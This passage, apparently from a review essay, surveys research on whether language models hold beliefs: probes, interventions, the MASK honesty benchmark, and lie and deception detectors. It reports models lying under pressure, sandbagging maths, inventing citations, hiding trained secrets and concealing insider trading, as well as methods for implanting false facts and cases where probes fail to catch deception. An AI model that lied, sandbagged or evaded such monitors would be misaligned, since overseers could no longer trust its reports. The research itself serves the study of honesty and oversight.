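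Probes on the last token's activation separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. The model's output probability did no better than chance on associated errors (AUC 0.49). Much of a probe's apparent success at detecting truth may therefore come from detecting errors in which the model had little to recall.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the method of sorting the errors guarantees some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers. They also directly altered the activations for the subject and the last token, and again found that the two kinds of answer depended on those activations in similar ways. Still, an AUC of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations retain some information about truth beyond the strength of recall.

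Associated errors made up about 29 per cent of mistakes about the most popular third of subjects, compared with 16 per cent of mistakes across all subjects. For the most popular third, 52 per cent of answers were correct, 14 per cent were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors.

### Do a model's own activations reveal more than another model's?

If a probe predicts that a model will answer a question wrongly, it may only have detected that the question is hard. A probe on another model's activations could detect that too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations contain additional, "privileged" information about whether its answer will be correct. They trained some probes on the activations of the model that would answer and others on those of a different model, using activations from the question alone in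 both cases.

Across all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one model answered correctly.

On these questions, a model's own activations predicted better on factual knowledge in every combination of three models and three data sets, but had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual knowledge was about 5 per cent of the gap between the other probe's AUC and a perfect score, so if the other probe had an AUC of 0.50, the model's own would have about 0.525. It appeared from roughly the 10th to 15th layer onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving particular facts.

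Selecting cases where the two models disagree may exaggerate the effect. In these cases, signs in the other model's activations that it will answer correctly would wrongly suggest that the first model will too. The result is still some evidence that each model has information specific to it. It does not show that the models use this information, because Ashuach and colleagues did not intervene on it.

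Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues combined a test of self-knowledge with an intervention. They gave models 30 examples in which an answer's dominance was labelled low, middle or high, without explaining the labels, and asked them to label new cases. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. When the researchers added an activation associated with the false answer, without changing the question's text, Gemma labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. The labels therefore depended partly on the model's internal state.

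### What interventions leave open

An intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing what the state represents. In the tests with the two painters, a model has to distinguish an object's real colour from the colour a character believes it to be. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes a part of the activation that carried the believed colour. Copying that part into a run that asked about the real colour moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the copied colour. The label "believed colour" was therefore too specific. The state seems to carry a colour, while a separate mechanism selects whether the answer concerns belief or reality.

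More than one complete description of a mechanism can also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that calculate simple logical functions. One was XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to calculate it:

- One algorithm could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check succeeds.
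- Another could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

Suppose a network receives the inputs 1 and 0, and outputs 1. A researcher replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run with the inputs 1 and 1. If that part records whether both inputs are 1, as in the first algorithm, the output should change to 0. If it records whether only the first input is 1, as in the second algorithm, the output should also change to 0. This swap alone can't distinguish the algorithms, so researchers make many swaps and calculate how often the network's output matches each algorithm's prediction.

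Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. For each of two candidate algorithms, they searched every subset of neurons for places where the network might carry out each step, and tested these by intervening on the neurons. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each in more than one set of neurons, so the interventions didn't determine which intermediate facts the network represented.

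Studying how components work together does not necessarily settle what a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends tracing circuits, groups of interacting components that produce a behaviour, because describing activations in isolation leaves out how the model combines them. But Méloux and colleagues found many circuits in their small network that could calculate XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of any given circuit. This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know what a network's states are about, though they suggest it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

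The problem gets worse if researchers allow any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some translation will perfectly match any given network to any given algorithm. A complicated enough translation can supply the structure that the network lacks.

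Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The translation scored perfectly even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. That makes simplicity a plausible additional test, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

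## Can internal signals be interpreted without behaviour?

A probe outputs a number, and researchers have to decide what it measures. They often check whether the state behind the number meets a list of conditions for belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that this method can work on its own, because other mental states meet much the same conditions. In their view, only behaviour across varied situations can distinguish belief from those states.

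### Believing and accepting

Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. To accept something is to treat it as true when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. If she is planning an outdoor wedding for 200 guests, she will act as though it will rain and hire a tent, but for a picnic with two friends she won't pack an umbrella.

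| What changes | What Maya believes about rain | What she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast gets worse, for the same event | Changes | May change |
| The wedding becomes a picnic, with the same forecast | Stays the same | Changes |

Acceptances, like beliefs, guide action, occur across all topics and have to be fairly coherent. A probe trained on true and false statements might therefore detect what a model accepts for the purposes of a conversation, which may not be what it believes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are far too coarse to tell the two apart, and that designing suitable training examples would be a research project in itself.

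Fragmented belief, the view on which David Lewis could hold three contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street and a railway, raises a similar problem. A model might treat a claim as true when it answers quiz questions and as false when it gives travel advice. If researchers trained and tested a probe only on quiz questions, the model would appear to have a single stable belief.

Intentions are also hard to identify from internal signals. When Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may select "hat" as the final word while writing a line that would also suit "cat". The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence against a real intention, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second plan open. The internal finding fits both descriptions, and Friedman and Duede would look at what the model does in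 other situations to decide between them.

### Feathers and electric fish

Friedman and Duede compare their argument to an earlier one about brains. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that analysing behaviour carefully was as important as the new tools for recording and manipulating neurons. They doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists.

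Their more detailed example concerns fish that find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly resembled communication between fish, while prey produced signals over a much narrower area. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

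This supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman and Duede's claim that internal methods are not even the largest part of the explanation. By watching the fish, the researchers learned which signals to try, but they still had to find out how the fish processed them. Similarly, Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements exposed a flaw in early truth probes, but researchers still had to train better probes.

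One reply draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who acknowledge that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans, but point out that researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers can't rerun Maya's decision with a smaller guest list while recording every neuron in her brain, but they could keep the evidence in a model's prompt fixed, raise the stakes, and record both the advice and the probe's score. If the advice changed and the score did not, the probe would more likely be measuring belief than acceptance.

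Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did something similar when they told Gemma to treat the user as authoritative. The instruction added no evidence for the false answer but made it more dominant in Gemma's activations, which suggests that the state they decoded was at least partly acceptance. Their internal measure revealed this only because they varied the situation. Friedman and Duede are therefore right that a probe's score means little without varied situations, but that is no reason to record only the model's outputs.

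### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about examining a system's internals. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. This takes more than identifying which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war could believe that the war has begun or aim to start it.

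Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes that another program would derive from the system's computations. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinitely long, since anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. He therefore suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

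The project descends from what philosophers in the 1970s called radical interpretation, which means working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while David Lewis's knew every physical fact about a man called Karl. Chalmers proposes starting from computational facts, which for a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could have complete information about Karl, but researchers can have nearly complete information about a model.

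Computational interpretation doesn't do without behaviour. A full description of a network determines the probabilities it would give to every possible output for every possible prompt, so Chalmers's interpreter has all the evidence about the model's behaviour that Davidson's would have, and more besides. A probe's score is a very small part of that evidence. Chalmers finds that each of the main existing methods provides some of what a thought log would need:

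| Method | What it can provide | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores activations one at a time to find those that produce an answer | The location of one stored fact | Researchers have to choose each fact in advance, and the results depend heavily on the prompt |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition is true according to the activations | Training requires known answers, and it is unclear how to extend the method to goals |
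| Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a short list of active features | A list of features that nobody chose in advance | The features are mostly concepts, with no record of how they combine into propositions |
| Chains of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes including goals | The text may misdescribe or omit what the model actually computes |

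Causal tracing shows how much these methods still rely on behaviour. Researchers used it to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, then edited the model to say that the tower was in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see it, which suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact. The researchers had complete access to the activations, but the problem appeared only when the prompt was worded differently.

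### More than one interpretation

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects that there may be no single thought log to recover. If interpretationists are right about attitudes, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, the log will depend on which one the interpreter chooses. The abstract concludes that philosophers must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

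The problem goes back to W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing won't show which, because the two are always in the same place. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and might equally well translate it as "part of the same animal as". The linguist can preserve either translation by making similar adjustments elsewhere. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which was correct.

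Beliefs and desires allow a similar trade-off. Suppose that someone takes an umbrella, and that we explain the decision by expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Two interpretations might be:

| | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of having no umbrella in the rain | −4 | −16 |
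| Value of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | −1 | −1 |
| Expected value of taking the umbrella | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Expected value of leaving it at home | −2 | −3.2 |

In interpretation 2, rain is less likely but everything that happens in the rain matters four times as much. This multiplies the expected value of every option by 1.6, so the options rank in the same order under both interpretations. A bet would not distinguish them either, because money won in the rain would also matter four times as much. We can construct an equivalent interpretation for any probabilities by dividing the probability of a state by some number, multiplying the value of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

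Assuming that a pound is worth the same to the person in any weather removes this freedom. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 will then be indifferent to an even bet on it, while someone who gives it 0.2 will prefer to bet against it. Researchers who test language models also rely on assumptions about value. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose patients, and assumed that the value of a diagnosis depended on whether the patient was ill, not on what the medical record contained. They point out that without this assumption, any pattern of diagnoses would fit some set of preferences, so there would be no need to suppose that the model had beliefs about illness.

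### Would internal facts settle it?

Internal facts could help us choose between the two interpretations of the umbrella example. Suppose the person were a robot with a component that stored the number 0.5. If that number rose when the forecast got worse, stayed the same when the robot's owner became more anxious about getting wet, and affected every decision that depended on the weather, we would have good reason to prefer interpretation 1. This reasoning still relies on the constraint that beliefs respond to evidence and desires generally don't. But nearly everyone accepts that constraint, and we might not have been able to apply it using the robot's behaviour alone.

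Quine's rabbit is a more difficult case because any activation that responds to rabbits also responds to undetached rabbit parts, and an intervention that makes a model write about one could equally count as making it write about the other. Chalmers says that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave many indeterminacies, and that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on information. Combining them does not help here, because whatever carries information about the presence of a rabbit carries the same information about its parts. We could insist on the simpler description, but simplicity would then be another constraint that we had imposed ourselves.

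Internal facts can therefore rule out some interpretations that behaviour allows, but probably not all of them. The remaining indeterminacy would affect people as well as models, so it gives no special reason to deny that models have beliefs. It also matters more in some cases than in others. Someone checking a model's decisions would need to know whether it overestimated the chance of rain or cared too much about getting wet, but would rarely need to know whether a log contained "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts".

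### What more varied behaviour can show

Friedman and Duede recommend studying models' behaviour while varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and the earlier conversation. One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models' stated views and choices both shifted after they debated the issue or read about it. Friedman and Duede consider this finding useful regardless of whether the models have beliefs.

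Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use varied situations to separate a model's statements from its beliefs. They define a belief as what a model consistently answers when it has no incentive to deceive. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release for an organisation with something to hide.
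2. In neutral prompts, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits the model to. If the neutral replies are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
4. If the model has a belief and its statement under pressure contradicts it, the benchmark counts the statement as a lie. Evasive replies do not count.

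This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely gives the wrong poverty rate in both situations is still honest, despite being inaccurate. If it gives the right rate in neutral prompts but a false one in the press release, it is accurate but dishonest. The researchers also avoided pressure prompts that offered new evidence, because that might change the model's belief. In effect, they changed the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, as in Maya's move from a wedding to a picnic.

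Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were widely used in early 2025, most of which have since been replaced. Among the ten for which they list figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 per cent. None was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The method may account for part of the correlation with honesty. By the study's definition, a model can lie only if it has a consistent belief, and larger models gave consistent answers to neutral prompts more often, so they had more opportunities to lie.

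The automatic labels agreed with human ones in 86.4 per cent of 150 sampled cases. When the researchers removed the pressure in a follow-up and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the benchmark was merely picking up accidental inconsistencies. But GPT-4o could have judged the statement false afterwards without having represented the true answer when it wrote it.

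MASK gives much better evidence of belief than a single answer does, but it relies on the neutral answers being sincere. A model trained to deny a fact in every situation would count as inaccurate but honest. If a model's beliefs were fragmented, a contradiction might also mean that the pressure prompt brought out a different belief. MASK also builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios without testing for it, so some of the "lies" may be better described as playing the part of a press officer.

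### Choices and stated reasons

Behaviour can also reveal what a model's explanations leave out. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that had mattered most. The options might be two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Neither option was better in every respect. The study covered four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, with and without extended reasoning.

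The weight each model gave to each attribute was estimated from its choices on 400 problems. Suppose the weights were 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for adherence, and that drug A was one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence but one level worse on safety. Efficacy and adherence would contribute 1.6 in favour of A and safety 0.9 in favour of B, giving A a lead of 0.7, which the logistic formula converts into a 67 per cent chance of choosing A. Efficacy would be the "driver", the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice. If the model chose A and said that adherence had mattered most, its explanation would not match the driver.

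On 100 new problems, these weights predicted the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time, but the attribute that the models named matched the driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the shortfall arises because the researchers calculated the driver from the predicted choice. When that prediction was wrong, a model that named an attribute favouring its actual choice could not match. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those would be about 76 per cent. Many of the other mismatches occurred where the top two attributes contributed almost equally. When the researchers instead calculated the driver from the model's actual choice, disagreement was 42 per cent in these cases and 11 per cent where one attribute was clearly ahead.

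The models' explanations were not arbitrary, however. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the explanations cited that attribute in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases.

The researchers tested which account was more accurate in 314 cases where the stated attribute and the driver differed. Removing the driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of these cases, while removing the stated attribute changed it in 36 per cent. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models did not always repeat them, but that cannot easily explain the difference. The models' choices were therefore a better guide to what influenced them than their explanations were, and the researchers found this without reading any activations.

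Freedman and Toni call these priorities "superficial beliefs", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, but claim only a weak version. The priorities are specific to artificial choices between two options, and Freedman and Toni did not test whether they connect to anything else a model takes to be true. The choices also had no consequences for the models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test of preferences, in which twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

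Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions by asking, in separate conversations about the same patient, how likely an illness was and whether the model would diagnose it. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the illness, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. If the model diagnoses 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 are ill compared with 10 of the other 60, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities lack.

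All four models tested failed this test on all four medical tasks. The failures were modest for the stronger models. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Like a probe, the test can reveal that a model has more information than it reports. It needs no access to activations, but the researchers need to know which patients were ill.

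Yamin and colleagues also combine the test with another, which checks that a model's decisions shift consistently as its stated probability rises. They prove that a model passes both exactly when its reports and decisions fit some roughly rational agent that actually holds the stated beliefs. No further test on the same reports and decisions could distinguish the model from such an agent unless researchers assumed more about what the model values. Even so, a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, as long as its decisions were consistent with the false report.

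## Can internal signals be trusted when a model's output is false or misleading?

If a model's reports and decisions all fit the same false story, comparing them will not reveal that the story is false. Researchers hope to detect this from the model's activations instead. To test whether a detector can do this, they need examples of model statements that they know are lies without relying on the detector.

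### Lies, reflexes and bluffs

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The model must hold that belief when it makes the statement, so having expressed it in another conversation is not enough. By this definition, a model can lie without intending to mislead anyone.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player bluffs because of what her opponent will conclude. A model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably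 has more in common with the dog than with the poker player.

Thormann argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions based on behaviour cannot reliably separate deception from error, and that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. He defines simplified versions of belief and desire by their joint function, which is to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. These beliefs and desires must also be able to combine in different ways. Unlike a table, a thermostat qualifies, because its temperature reading and its target can change separately and together determine whether the heating comes on.

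This makes it less controversial to say a model has the ingredients of deception, but researchers still have to identify which states play these roles. Thormann also allows that a model trained to please people might acquire the false "belief" that all of a user's ideas are brilliant, in which case its flattery would be an error rather than deception.

### Knowing that an example is a lie

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying if it still believes the sky is blue. But it might have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence without any belief about the sky's colour. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting.

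Prompts create similar doubts. The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a passage of fiction, describing the agent's posture and racing pulse before having him say that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* casts doubt on whether Gemini believed it was in that situation. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to send such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher.

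Other prompts may change what a model believes. When the same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, although convincing evidence sometimes worked. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK character once they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was sincere when it made that false claim.

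Tests of lie detectors are also circular in a way that better prompts cannot fix. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any method of confirming that a model holds the contrary belief is itself a way of detecting the lie. Tests can therefore include only lies that some method already exposes, and a detector may do worse on lies that leave no other evidence.

### A probe for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on pairs of examples where a model stated the same true fact, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. The probe learned to distinguish the two sets of activations, and they used its average score over a reply to measure deception. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested it in situations where the model deceived people spontaneously. In one, the model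 plays a trading bot that receives a tip it is not allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

According to the published results, the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each reply by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive replies.

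That is still far better than chance, so the probe was detecting something related to deception. What it detected is less clear, because both halves of each training pair contained a true statement and differed only in the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that such pairs capture an intent to deceive. They also found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance, so a probe may depend heavily on how its makers asked for dishonesty.

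### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes respond to falsehood or to something that usually accompanies it. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave them 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant, even when it was true to the character.

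Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so from the prompt alone, since only the false answers followed a description of a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same description. In a further test, the true answer broke an instruction that the false answer followed. They asked the model to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, then used the probe to score the replies "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

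| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus questions the model was told to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

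Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row themselves. Its training data included cases where the obedient answer was false, which trained it not to rely on obedience. They expect other misleading cues to remain. For example, on Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their special tests almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

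The last row is good evidence that a probe can use a model's activations to distinguish truth from falsehood, even while the model plays a character who gets the facts wrong. But detecting falsehood is different from detecting deception. A probe of this kind would flag every false line the model produces in character, even if the model, like an actor playing a flat-earther, isn't trying to mislead anyone.

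### From one kind of lie to another

Probes often transfer well between topics. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, each topic had only 12 facts, and the probe may have learned to recognise a template that the lies shared.

Probes transfer much less reliably between different reasons for lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of factual truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which a model tells to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. Probes transferred considerably better between sycophantic lies and the other types in models that had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. That training seems to have made sycophantic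 lies look different internally from other falsehoods.

If each kind of lie leaves a different trace, developers could use a separate probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single general probe raised the AUC by only 0.032 over earlier probes, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. But they chose those probes after seeing the results, whereas someone monitoring a model would need to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

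The largest comparison uses Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it as seven sets of lies and honest replies, 72,863 in total, from four models. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried several kinds of probe on four of these sets, using a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table compares a simple linear probe trained on other examples of deception with one trained on the same kind of lie as the one it is tested on. Each range covers activations from two depths in the model.

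| What the model lies about | AUC, trained on other deception | AUC, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, such as a human or an AI | 0.76–0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40–0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.31–0.64 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13–0.14 | 0.94–0.95 |

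The transferred probe had an average AUC of 0.47, and the specialised probe averaged 0.93. The specialised probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply had been deceptive, but this advantage does not explain the gap, because a transferred probe that also used the follow-up question averaged only 0.41. The activations evidently differ between lies and honest replies in each set, and the transferred probes rely on the wrong difference. Reversing the predictions of the probe in the bottom row would raise its AUC to about 0.87, but nobody would know to do so without labelled lies of that kind. The specialised probes may also have learned some peculiarity of each set that is unrelated to lying.

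Lies about hazardous knowledge are also hard to detect with other methods. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, the best overall detector on Liars' Bench was another language model that read the conversation, but it could not detect these lies because the conversation does not show whether the model being tested could have answered. *The Geometry of Lies* therefore compares a model's activations on questions it can answer with those on questions nobody can answer, then checks which set the activations during a denial resemble.

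Even a reliable sign of knowledge would not prove that the denial was a lie. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some models deny abilities they plainly have in other conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* leaves open whether such models are aware of these abilities when they deny them.

### Models that keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, so that they could be more certain the models were lying. Some models acted on the assumption that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on maths problems in English, or invented academic citations. The researchers wrote a description of each behaviour and put it in a model's prompt. They lightly edited the model's replies, then trained the model on them with the description removed.

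The models wrote out their reasoning before replying, and the researchers discarded replies in which this reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested some models on new tasks that depended indirectly on the secret. A model that "believed" the user was a woman used feminine forms when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French. The gender models acted on their secret in 60 or 78 per cent of such tasks, depending on which version of Qwen the researchers had trained. That is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, though the models were far from perfectly consistent.

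The next table compares detectors on these secrets and on ordinary lies that the model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
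| Probe on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes-or-no probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUCs fell less than the balanced accuracies. In the top row, lies still tended to receive higher scores than honest replies, but the threshold was in the wrong place, as it was for the model that always answered YES. A different threshold would recover some of the loss, but choosing it would require examples of the lies the detector is supposed to find.

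Cooney and colleagues also gave untrained models the gender secret in a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so training probably caused the probe's decline. The other two detectors did poorly even with the prompt, which suggests that this kind of secret differed from the cases they were developed on, however the model acquired it.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to be better at catching prompted lies in more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). It is unclear whether this holds for trained secrets, because the researchers tested those on only two similar models. Training pressure may also weaken a signal that was once reliable, and the researchers did not test their detectors under such pressure.

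### Implanted facts

Researchers can also train a model to accept a falsehood and then check whether its behaviour and its activations agree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news stories to an inverse cube law of gravity. The researchers compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, and training on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another model wrote as if the claim were true.

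One implanted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the implanted claims in tasks like these when the researchers used either the prompt or the documents, but direct edits mostly failed.

When challenged, the model often abandoned claims implanted by a prompt but mostly kept those implanted by documents, apart from some of the least plausible. The researchers either told it that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the methods by training models on documents to believe whatever a marked part of the prompt stated.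 This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still abandoned the beliefs after several turns of argument.

Slocum and colleagues applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For most claims implanted by either method, the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. With prompted claims, this conflicted with the models' behaviour under challenge. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never genuinely believed the claims. That may be too quick, because being told that one's information is false is a reason to change one's mind, and for a chat model it is also a new instruction that competes with the old one. That the models abandoned the claims when challenged shows that the belief was not stable, but the probe may still have been right about the earlier conversation, where the model may have accepted the claim much as Maya accepts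 that it will rain on a wedding.

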